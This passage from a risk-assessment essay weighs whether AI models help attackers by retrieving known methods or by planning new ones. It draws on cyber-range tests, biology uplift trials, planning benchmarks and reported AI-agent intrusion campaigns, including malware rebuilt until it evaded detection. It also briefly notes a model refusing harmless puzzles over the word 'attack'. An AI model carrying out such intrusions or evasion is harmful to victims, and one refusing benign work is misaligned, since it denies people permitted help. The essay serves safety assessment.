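A defender of the retrieval view can reply that GTG-10007's method is not new. People have long looked for flaws by reading code, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess. Most of the flaws are also of familiar types, such as a missing check on a number. On this argument, a model that applies the usual search to a new program is only adapting a known procedure to a particular target, even if the flaw it finds is new. Anthropic seems to see its cases this way, since it reports zero-days but says that no operation depended on "some entirely novel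 technique that defenders have never seen".

By the definitions used here, the argument works for the search, because manuals and experts' usual practice supply it and the basic method stays the same. They do not supply the attack that the search finds. As far as anyone knows, no document had described the hacktivist's way into a WordPress site before the hacktivist used it. The case is therefore adaptation if the "procedure" is the search, but something new if the procedure is the break-in.

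If the search itself counts as the known procedure, the retrieval view still holds for zero-days but loses much of its practical value. The view usually implies a limit on harm, because attackers with a model can do only what public and expert knowledge already allows, though more easily. Defenders can then prepare by working through a list of known attacks. If "look for a mistake until you find one" is also a known procedure, that limit disappears, because the search can lead to attacks that are on nobody's list, and defenders can no longer use the view to decide what to prepare for.

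It would also become very hard to refute, as it does under any loose definition of adaptation. Even finding the hidden symmetry in HAWK would count as adaptation, because much of science consists of proposing, testing and revising ideas.

In a more modest version of the retrieval view, most uplift comes from known methods, including known ways of searching for flaws, but some of the resulting attacks will be new. This version fits the evidence, and allowing for new attacks weakens the retrieval view little while most intrusions start with a known flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. It would weaken the view much more if cheap searches made new flaws a common way in, because a list of published attacks would then be a poor guide to what attackers could do.

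Evidence against the retrieval view does not automatically support the planning view. Most of the thousand runs on OpenBSD were separate attempts at a similar task, and success in such a search depends more on skill with code and a large number of tries than on a long plan. Combining several flaws into one exploit is closer to planning, because each flaw has to provide something that the next one needs. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and assemble those into complete attacks. A planning benchmark might detect that ability, but it would probably miss skill at the simpler search, which has already found far more flaws.

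The search also depends on a quick and reliable test. Software can confirm almost perfectly whether a memory error, the type of flaw Carlini and colleagues concentrated on, is real. Flaws in a program's logic have no such test because they don't cause a crash. In cryptography, some attacks are easier to check than others. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys, but a small speed-up like the one on AES may need experts to check it even when a computer has checked the proof.

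## Tests of whole attacks, where long adaptive planning should matter

An attacker who fails to find a software flaw loses little and can start again. In a whole attack, each step depends on the ones before it, and a mistake can ruin everything that follows, so this is where the planning view is most likely to be right. Researchers now have several tests that score complete operations, and two recent espionage campaigns show what AI agents have done over days or weeks in real attacks.

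### Why a whole attack should be harder than its parts

The best argument for the planning view starts from how errors compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would do well on any test of single steps. But one well-known simulated attack has 32 steps, and the model would finish only about 3% of its attempts at it (0.9³²). To finish half, it would have to get each step right nearly 98% of the time.

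But attackers can often try again. If the model detects each failure and gets one more attempt with the same odds, its chance of completing a step rises to 99%, and of finishing the attack to 72%. Detecting and fixing mistakes can therefore matter more than avoiding them, and according to the planning view, models and unskilled attackers are bad at detecting and fixing them.

Defended targets also respond. A failed attempt may alert somebody who can lock the attacker out, so a second try isn't always available.

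| Invented case, with 90% success on each try | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| No second tries | about 3% |
| One second try at each step | about 72% |
| One second try, but each first failure has a one-in-five chance of ending the attack | about 40% |

Some mistakes can't be repaired, and one of them can make a whole attack fail even if every other step is right. On the planning view, tests of knowledge therefore overrate a model when they give it credit for parts of an attack that it couldn't put together. Similarly, an examiner who averages marks for each part of a bread recipe might give nine out of ten to one that leaves out turning on the oven.

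### Simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

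Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, which test single skills. It succeeded less often on the whole attack, as the planning view predicts, but the two tests differ in difficulty as well as length.

The model probably got stuck at a few hard places rather than steadily accumulating small errors. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven unfinished ones averaged about 18. If every step had carried the same small risk of ending the attempt, those seven would have stopped after about 12 steps on average.

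Computing power helped it get past them. AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. A low score on such a test can therefore reflect the tester's token limit as well as the model's ability to plan.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck alone could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. If the improvement is real, it needn't have been large. If all steps are equally hard, raising the success rate on each from about 96% to 98% would double the completion rate. A model can therefore go from usually failing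 at whole attacks to usually succeeding while its scores on single-step tests barely change.

AISI also measures the length of the individual cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so AISI had no tasks long enough to show where the model would start to fail.

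Neither of these ranges had defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. The models could retry as often as their token budget allowed, which removes much of the difficulty central to the planning view. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, a simulated company with stronger security and no planted way in, is a better test. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

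*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company's network had separate corporate, management and research sections, and that the models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026), the newer model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and the older one in 11 of 11, not counting a twelfth run that an unrelated fault cut short.

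How the models succeeded matters more here than how often. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines and built their own tools. AISI called this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in any earlier range. If no available procedure supplied the techniques they came up with, this is novel planning by the definition used here, and the clearest public case of a model doing it in a whole attack.

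The models had some advantages. A setup mistake let them reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off too. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems, so the models had less to explore but also fewer weak points to attack. All 23 successes were against this one network, so they show that the models can attack it reliably but are much weaker evidence of how the models would do elsewhere.

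Most importantly for the planning view, Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no human or AI team responding to the attack. Other testers have found that models do less well when they have to avoid notice. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every simulated network attack in a set of short challenges but at only 52% of those on evading detection, barely better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which suggests its hardest targets were tougher than Zero Energy or at least of a different kind.

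Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up, when an automated defender closed off routes and changed the network's rules during an attack. Alias Robotics sells automated defence, so it has an interest in this result, but the result is what one would expect from the arithmetic of second tries.

A different test suggests that the ability to complete a whole attack doesn't have to come from the model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether 18 models could break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Adding simple scaffolding then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. As with GTG-1002's framework, testing the models alone would have missed the effect of the scaffolding.

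Zero Energy shows that the best models can now carry out long, adaptive plans on networks without active defenders, so anyone who accepts the planning view should now expect attacks to get worse once criminals have models like these. OpenAI's safety rules include a similar idea. A model can reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

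By the autumn, real attacks showed little sign of such a change. Martin (2026) wrote in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Over the summer, models from several companies had also reached real systems during security tests, most of them by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Even a model capable of original research does not need it when an easier way in is available.

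In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. But after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that their calculation of risk had changed. The annual review is mostly about attackers' behaviour, while Zero Energy is evidence about what they may soon be able to do.

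### Trials with expert biologists

Nobody can safely test a biological attack by running it from start to finish, so developers ask specialists to grade written work instead. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, covers two such trials, whose results are easy to confuse.

In the first, biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons worked on a virology protocol. Those with the model reportedly scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. That is a much larger gain than experts got from GPT-4 in OpenAI's trial published in 2024.

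Graders also counted "critical failures", presumably mistakes that would each make the work fail. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. An answer can earn nearly two-thirds of the marks and still be useless, which is the planning view's point about fatal flaws.

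However, the same count shows how quickly that could change. If critical failures were scattered at random among the answers, an average of 6.6 per answer would leave about one answer in 700 with none, and an average of 4.3 would leave about one in 70. Removing a third of the failures would therefore make an answer with none about ten times as likely. These figures are only illustrative, because real failures probably cluster in the weaker answers. Even so, an average score would hide such a change.

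The second trial asked participants to plan a whole catastrophic scenario. Graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. This is slightly weaker than finding that no plan was viable, because a viable plan that owed little to the model would not have counted.

Mythos Preview did very well on individual tasks. It scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 22%, and passed the benchmark Anthropic had set for long written virology tasks. But in a design task with two requirements, it could meet either one but not reliably both at once. *CB Threat Models*, from the same online summary, lists other weaknesses that Anthropic found. The model tended to choose complicated approaches over practical ones, was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones, and did badly where the work needed a novel idea.

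These are much closer to failures of planning than anything in the novices' laboratory trial. But a biologist with good judgement might supply what the model lacks, and the participants in this trial were experts. Either their judgement wasn't enough or they trusted the model's too much, and we can't tell which from the published scores.

Anthropic's safety policy separates help with known weapons from help with new ones, which is close to the distinction between retrieval and novel planning. Anthropic treats its recent models as capable of the first kind of help but not the second. For Claude Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment" than before, and said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It reached the same overall verdict on the later Mythos 5.1, mostly because testers still found the model's strategic judgement and ideas lacking.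 This verdict will need frequent checking, because judgement is one of the things developers are trying hardest to improve.

### New biological threats as the bottleneck

Some people think planning matters most for the worst biological attacks. Montague argued in 2023 that the main obstacle to such an attack is the research needed to create a new threat, especially testing it under realistic conditions. On this account, people used to overlook the research stage because the earlier stages were so hard, but it becomes the main barrier as biotechnology makes those stages easier.

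If Montague is right, planning would be decisive for these attacks almost by definition, because a model can't retrieve answers that nobody has found. Someone would have to choose which experiments to do, interpret disappointing results and decide when to abandon an approach, and these are the abilities that Anthropic's testers found weakest. A model that helps thousands of novices repeat published work would do little to make the worst attacks more feasible.

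But the 2023 classroom exercise at MIT suggested that once a scientist publishes a discovery, everyone else can look it up instead of planning how to reach it.

The argument also doesn't show that planning is the main constraint on the research. Realistic testing requires facilities, staff, money and years of secrecy, which even perfect planning doesn't supply. Aum Shinrikyo had several of these and still failed with biological weapons. A model that became much better at planning research might therefore help a state programme a great deal but a small group very little.

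An attack can kill many people without being the worst one possible. So Montague's argument limits how far the retrieval view applies to the most extreme attacks, but it doesn't weaken the claim that known methods are enough for serious harm.

### Malware that agents rebuilt until it passed

The espionage group GTG-20006, whose activities Anthropic considers consistent with those of the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, shows that a long operation can need little planning. When its malware was detected, for example, its agents kept rebuilding it until it evaded detection.

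This process could run for many rounds, and only one had to succeed. If each rebuild had a one-in-five chance of passing, 20 rebuilds would give the group about a 99% chance of at least one success. A plan that needed 20 steps to all succeed, each with the same one-in-five chance, would essentially never work. The group got a clear test result after every attempt and lost only time when one failed.

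The rebuilding was adaptation by the definitions used here if the agents used familiar ways of disguising malware, and Anthropic doesn't say that they invented new ones. Anthropic says that attackers can outpace defenders like this "at least in theory", but a version that passes the group's own checks might still fail against a defender who watches what the program does.

The rest of the campaign involved more planning. The group broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi, used that access to infect guests' devices, and combined the results with stolen guest records to pick out people connected with Ukraine. In another operation, it took over the central account server of a North African government technology authority and stole more than 300,000 national identity records. Each stage depended on the one before, as in the attacks the planning view describes.

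In Anthropic's account, people did most of that planning. Agents researched targets, set up the phishing operation, watched for successful break-ins and, under the operator's direction, moved through victims' networks. The operator spent most of their effort revising the written instructions that the agents followed. Those instructions were in effect reusable plans, which a person repaired when they stopped working.

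### The intrusion into Taiwanese government systems

AI agents seem to have made more of the decisions themselves in an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August but did not publicly blame any state. Between 1 and 4 July, the agents started from one government website and found 21 systems connected to it. They took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. The operation then spread to the nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and some of the government's technology suppliers.

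The attacker had combined two open-source agent projects into a framework that could run up to eight agents at once, in 12 waves. The agents chose which systems to investigate and when to move on to new organisations. They also found public documentation for the government's login system and decided to study it, but this led to no confirmed way in.

The agents used familiar methods. They guessed weak passwords, used information that the login systems gave to anyone who asked, and exploited known types of mistake. They searched public databases for techniques as they went, so retrieval made up much of the attack. Tenable describes the agents' behaviour as truly adaptive but the techniques as ordinary, and says that AI mainly changed their speed and how many could run at once.

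The campaign therefore has the length and the chain of dependent decisions that the planning view emphasises, but not the novelty. As far as the public accounts allow a comparison, it also went further than the GTG-1002 operation, with less supervision. But an agent that can get into one system after another through weak passwords doesn't have to recover from many failures, and nothing in the public account suggests that a defender tried to stop this campaign while it was under way. The number of dead ends the agents met, and how they got out of them, would be better evidence of their planning than the number of systems they reached.

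Tenable's account of another case, an extortion campaign, offers a little evidence on that. When an agent's attempt to insert login details failed, the agent found the cause, a missing piece of software, and sent corrected commands within 31 seconds. This was a standard repair, but the attacker who breached 600 firewalls earlier in the year had repeatedly got stuck at such points. An attacker whose agent can make many small repairs in a row may not need a clever plan.

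Most of the detail about the Taiwan attack comes from one company, Dream Security, which analysed the attacker's leaked files. It suspects a link to China, but no other firm has confirmed one. Tenable sells products that find the kinds of weakness the agents exploited, so it too benefits if people take the attack seriously. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, called the operation "near-autonomous rather than completely independent", because people had chosen the targets, set the goals and assembled the framework.

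## Planning benchmarks as predictors of misuse

Tests on simulated networks and trials with expert biologists take so long that developers often release newer models before the results come out. A planning benchmark is much quicker, because a computer can set the problems and mark the answers. If its scores predicted how much a model helps attackers, assessors could use it as an early warning and keep the slow tests for the models that most need them. Nobody has yet shown that the scores predict this.

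### Stacking blocks

*PlanBench* is the best-known planning benchmark for language models, and its main puzzle is Blocksworld. A hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put one down, lift one off another block or stack one on another. It can't move a block that has something on top of it.

In one problem from the benchmark, a yellow block sits on an orange block and a red block sits on a blue one. The goal is to get the orange block onto the red one. The shortest plan has four steps:

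1. Lift yellow off orange.
2. Put yellow on the table.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.

A program called VAL checks the plan by keeping a list of facts, such as which block is on which. Before each step it checks whether the rules allow the action, and afterwards it updates the list. A plan that began by picking up the orange block would fail at the first step, because the yellow block is still on top of it. Any plan passes if every step is allowed and the goal is true at the end. GPT-4's plan for this problem had six steps because it also moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. The plan was valid but failed a separate test of efficiency.

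Blocksworld is a standard exercise in computer science, so a model may solve it by drawing on similar examples in its training data. To test for this, researchers made a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and a block that sits on another block "craves" it. The prompt still contains all the rules. The disguise therefore doesn't make the problem harder for a program that works from the rules, but it removes most of the clues for a model that relies on memorized text about blocks.

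A lower score on the disguised problems shows that the familiar names were helping, but not that the model can't plan at all. People would probably find the disguised version harder too. However, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained how to translate them back. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer them because doing so would be harmful, perhaps in response to words like "attack". A low score can therefore reflect a safeguard as well as a lack of ability.

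### Results from 2022 to 2024

The table shows the share of 600 problems that each model solved. The first two models saw one worked example and the others saw none.

| Model | Ordinary Blocksworld | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT-3 | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

Kambhampati, whose research group built the benchmark, used the early results to argue in 2024 that language models in general perform "universal approximate retrieval", in which they rebuild likely answers word by word from patterns in their training data and do not search for a plan. He thought that people who saw a model plan successfully were often doing the planning themselves, since someone who knows the right answer can steer a model towards it just by asking it to try again. He compared this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to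 do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

Kambhampati argued that GPT-4 could not plan reliably, and joked that anyone could stop a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem. Even if he was right, people could still misuse a model, because it could supply any procedure that had been written down, which is all the retrieval view requires. His claim was more reassuring about novices than about experts, because novices can't steer a model towards an answer they don't know.

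The other tests in *PlanBench* come closer to testing adaptation. GPT-4 solved 65.3% of problems it could finish by reusing part of a plan it had just seen, and 48.1% of those where something changed partway through. Both scores are higher than the 34.3% for making a plan from scratch, as one would expect on the retrieval view. But the reuse problems required only the first part of the old plan, and the prompts for the replanning problems described the change, whereas noticing the change is much of the difficulty in a real laboratory or network.

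OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first model in these tests to do well on the disguised puzzles. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that it was a different kind of system, an "approximate reasoner", but it solved only about 24% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. When they gave it 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote complete plans for 54. Attackers also need to recognise when a task is impossible, since the person who breached 600 firewalls wasted time on systems that the owners had already patched.

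### Models of 2025 and 2026

Kambhampati's claim no longer describes the best models. The 2026 revision of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several models on 360 new problems from eight kinds of puzzle. These were far harder than the problems in *PlanBench*. Some had hundreds of blocks, while *PlanBench*'s Blocksworld problems have at most five and need at most 16 steps.

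Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems, and the best specialised planning program solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The comparison favours the models in one respect, because each planning program had half an hour on a single processor while the models ran on large clusters of chips. Gemini's results also varied between puzzles. It solved more Blocksworld problems than any planning program, but in a puzzle about planetary rovers it solved only about half as many as the best of them.

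When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini's total fell only to 231, while GPT-5's fell to 152. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised the original puzzle from its structure, so renaming no longer separates recall from planning as cleanly as it did with GPT-4. But Gemini never recognised four of the eight puzzles, and its total on those fell only from 141 to 134, a result that recall can't explain.

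Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) disguised the blocks more deeply, as an abstract network of points, in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. Gemini 3 Pro still found the shortest possible plan for some very large problems, although it failed more often than with ordinary blocks. When two of the blocks it needed were in the same tower, so that moving one affected the other, its plans worked about as often as before but were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary. An attack has many such interactions between steps, though an attacker seldom needs the shortest plan.

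Scores on the original benchmark have become hard to interpret. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 3 Flash, a small and cheap model, solved 97% of the disguised Blocksworld problems on its own, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. Across four of the benchmark's puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%, while the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged about 77%. GPT-5.4's low scores are more likely due to how the researchers ran it, such as how much reasoning it did before answering, than to worse planning ability. The researchers also used a language model to compare each answer with a reference plan, which is less reliable than VAL and might reject a plan that works.

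The score depended on a setting, so a risk assessment based on it would have too. An assessor who saw only these numbers would conclude that GPT-5.4 was a much weaker planner than a model from the year before.

### Time horizons

METR (2026) tests agents on tasks closer to real work, drawn from software engineering and research, and compares the results with how long people took to do the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a four-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes people four hours.

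The usual way to estimate the horizon assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour one. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, so a 50% horizon can't be compared directly with the 80% figures that AISI uses for hacking tasks.

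Statisticians have tested how well this formula fits. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the speed of the trend hardly depends on how one treats the times people take, but that a plausible error in those times could make any one horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3.

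Many of the tasks are also now too easy for the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. The models were much better at coding, where software can check the answer.

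Time horizons should be a better guide to misuse than block puzzles, because an agent has to act, see what went wrong and continue. But they describe a model working alone on tasks where nobody is trying to stop it, so they don't measure uplift. If a person could already do the task, a model with a long horizon may save them a lot of time without giving them a new ability.

### Why a score can mislead in both directions

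A low planning score is reassuring only if the attacker needs the model to make the plan. Someone who follows a published procedure already has one. An attacker can also get the plan from software. In the experiment by La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-5.4's success on the disguised puzzles rose from 33% to 100% when it only had to translate each problem into a formal language and an ordinary planning program worked out the steps.

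*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argues that a model that can't plan by itself may still be very useful if it suggests ideas and a reliable outside program checks them. Hackers often get such a check with no extra work, while biologists may wait weeks for a result and then not know what caused it. A model that plans poorly but has a good checker is therefore a more realistic danger in cyberattacks than in biology.

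A high score can mislead just as easily. In Blocksworld, the rules are complete and every action works, but a novice with a perfect plan for a real experiment still has to carry it out. Models had already become much better at planning puzzles by the time of the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 of the 360 problems set by Corrêa and colleagues, while GPT-4.1, released months before the trial, solved 20. Yet novices who had models of that generation were no more likely to finish the laboratory work than those without them.

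High scores don't guarantee good results in office work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its overall index of AI ability.

### How to test the prediction

The direct test is to take several models, measure each one's planning score and its uplift on the same harmful or similar task, and see whether the two rankings agree. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

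ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Five models can be ranked in 120 ways. If planning were unrelated to uplift, each order would be equally likely, so the chance of a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be 2/120, or 1.7%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. But if just two neighbouring models swap places, the correlation is 0.9, and the chance of a result at least that extreme in either direction is 10/120, or 8.3%. A correlation across five models is therefore significant only if it is perfect, and with four models even a perfect correlation is not significant.

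The correlation needed for statistical significance falls as more models are tested. *FUSE* (2026), which tests models for dangerous knowledge and resistance to misuse, puts it at about 0.57 for 12 models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how results from fewer models can mislead. Two safety tests seemed to rank seven models in nearly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

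A significant correlation between planning scores and uplift would not show that planning ability explains the uplift. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so an unrelated test, such as one of French grammar, might also predict it. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites earlier work on 591 models in which scores on 12 different tests had an average correlation of 0.73. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that tests of the same ability rank models in similar orders, but tests of the same safety property often don't.

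Researchers therefore need to ask whether planning predicts uplift among models of equal general ability. A partial correlation estimates this. Write r(PU) for the correlation between planning and uplift, and r(PG) and r(UG) for the correlation of each with general ability. Then

partial r = (r(PU) − r(PG) × r(UG)) / √((1 − r(PG)²)(1 − r(UG)²))

If planning scores and uplift have a correlation of 0.7, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability, then the partial correlation between planning and uplift, controlling for general ability, is (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17. General ability therefore accounts for almost all of the apparent power of planning scores to predict uplift.

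No public study seems to have made this comparison. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a similar one as future work. Researchers would use past trials to work out how benchmark scores translate into uplift, then estimate the uplift of new models from their scores. The published uplift studies they review contain little data for this. The best comparison they list covers three Claude models on one task, planning how to acquire a biological weapon. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as people without a model, compared with 1.7 times for Sonnet 4 and 1.5 times for Sonnet 3.7. If a planning benchmark ranked the three models in the same order, that would not show that it predicts uplift, because two rankings of three models will be either identical or exactly reversed by chance one time in three.

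A convincing study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5. If each model were tested with as many users as the model group in the Active Site trial, the study would need about 2,300 people. Judging by that trial, each estimate of uplift would still be rough.

Researchers could start more cheaply with harmless tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make AI training software run faster. The researchers randomly gave each person one of two Claude models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Researchers could add more models to such a study, rank them by uplift, and compare that ranking with the models' planning scores. They would then have to show that uplift on the harmless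 task predicts uplift on a harmful one, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing this first on pairs of similar tasks.

### How much weight to give each kind of evidence

Until someone runs that study, assessors have to decide how much a planning score should change their minds. They can compare how often dangerous and less dangerous models would get the same score. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of models that give large uplift pass a planning benchmark, and so do 80% of models that don't. An assessor who estimated a 20% chance of large uplift should raise that estimate only to 22% after a pass. After a fail, the estimate should drop to about 11%, or by less if attackers can get the plan elsewhere.

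| Threat | Evidence that should count most | Weight for planning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices using known methods | Trials comparing people with a model to people with only the internet | Very low |
| Mass intrusion | Victims and costs per attacker in real campaigns | Very low |
| Defended targets | Whole attacks against active defenders | Moderate, if the test includes surprises |
| Novel weapons | Trials with expert teams and tests of research judgement | Low for puzzles, higher for open-ended research |

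Novices using known methods already have a plan, so their success depends on whether they can follow it and fix common mistakes. In biology and chemistry, laboratory trials measure this ability best. But trials become outdated quickly, and Luca Righetti warns in his essay for METR that they may underestimate real attackers, who have longer to learn how to use a model. Assessors should treat an old trial's finding of little uplift as a starting estimate, and raise it if newer models give better troubleshooting advice.

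For mass intrusion, the best evidence is how many victims an attacker reaches in a week, at what cost, and how that compares with similar attackers who don't use AI. Tests should include cheap downloadable models running in the frameworks that criminals use. A model that gives up on every difficult target can still do a lot of damage in mass intrusion. The attacker's own skill is also a poor guide, since it was only weakly related to risk among the accounts that Anthropic banned.

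The planning view is more plausible for attacks on defended targets, and planning tests deserve more attention there. Tests on simulated networks should still count for more than planning tests, provided that defenders respond and testers give the model good scaffolding. Time horizons for hacking tasks can help between those tests. A planning benchmark would be more useful here if it hid some facts, changed others without warning and made some mistakes irreversible.

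Novel weapons are the one threat for which known procedures can't be enough. Blocksworld isn't a good test of this threat because the planner knows all the rules, which a scientist developing something new would have to discover. Tests of whether a model can choose the next experiment or tell a good research idea from a bad one are much closer to the problem.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested whether seven models could choose and operate programs for biological design. Many scored around 80% when asked which program performed a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. This suggests that the models were better at recalling what a program does than at judging when to use it. They could also run the programs, though most did so inconsistently.

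Trials with teams of experts would provide the best evidence on novel weapons. They are harder to run than trials with novices, and Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now. In the meantime, a model's poor performance on open-ended research should reassure assessors more about misuse by a small group than by a state programme, whose scientists could supply the judgement the model lacks.

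## Safeguards built against known threats

AI developers have to decide what their models should refuse before researchers have settled how much planning matters. OpenAI and Anthropic both set a first biological and chemical threshold that covers help with known weapons, and a higher one that covers help with new weapons. Both companies therefore accept the retrieval view's weaker claim, that serious harm doesn't require novelty.

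### Thresholds for known and new weapons

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before it releases the model. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, a definition that would exclude some of the Active Site volunteers.

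A model reaches the "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to the right equipment, it can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help. Fully automating the production of a known threat is therefore enough. OpenAI says it would halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

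OpenAI gives planning a lower status, listing "long-range autonomy" (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction) as a research subject with no High or Critical thresholds of its own.

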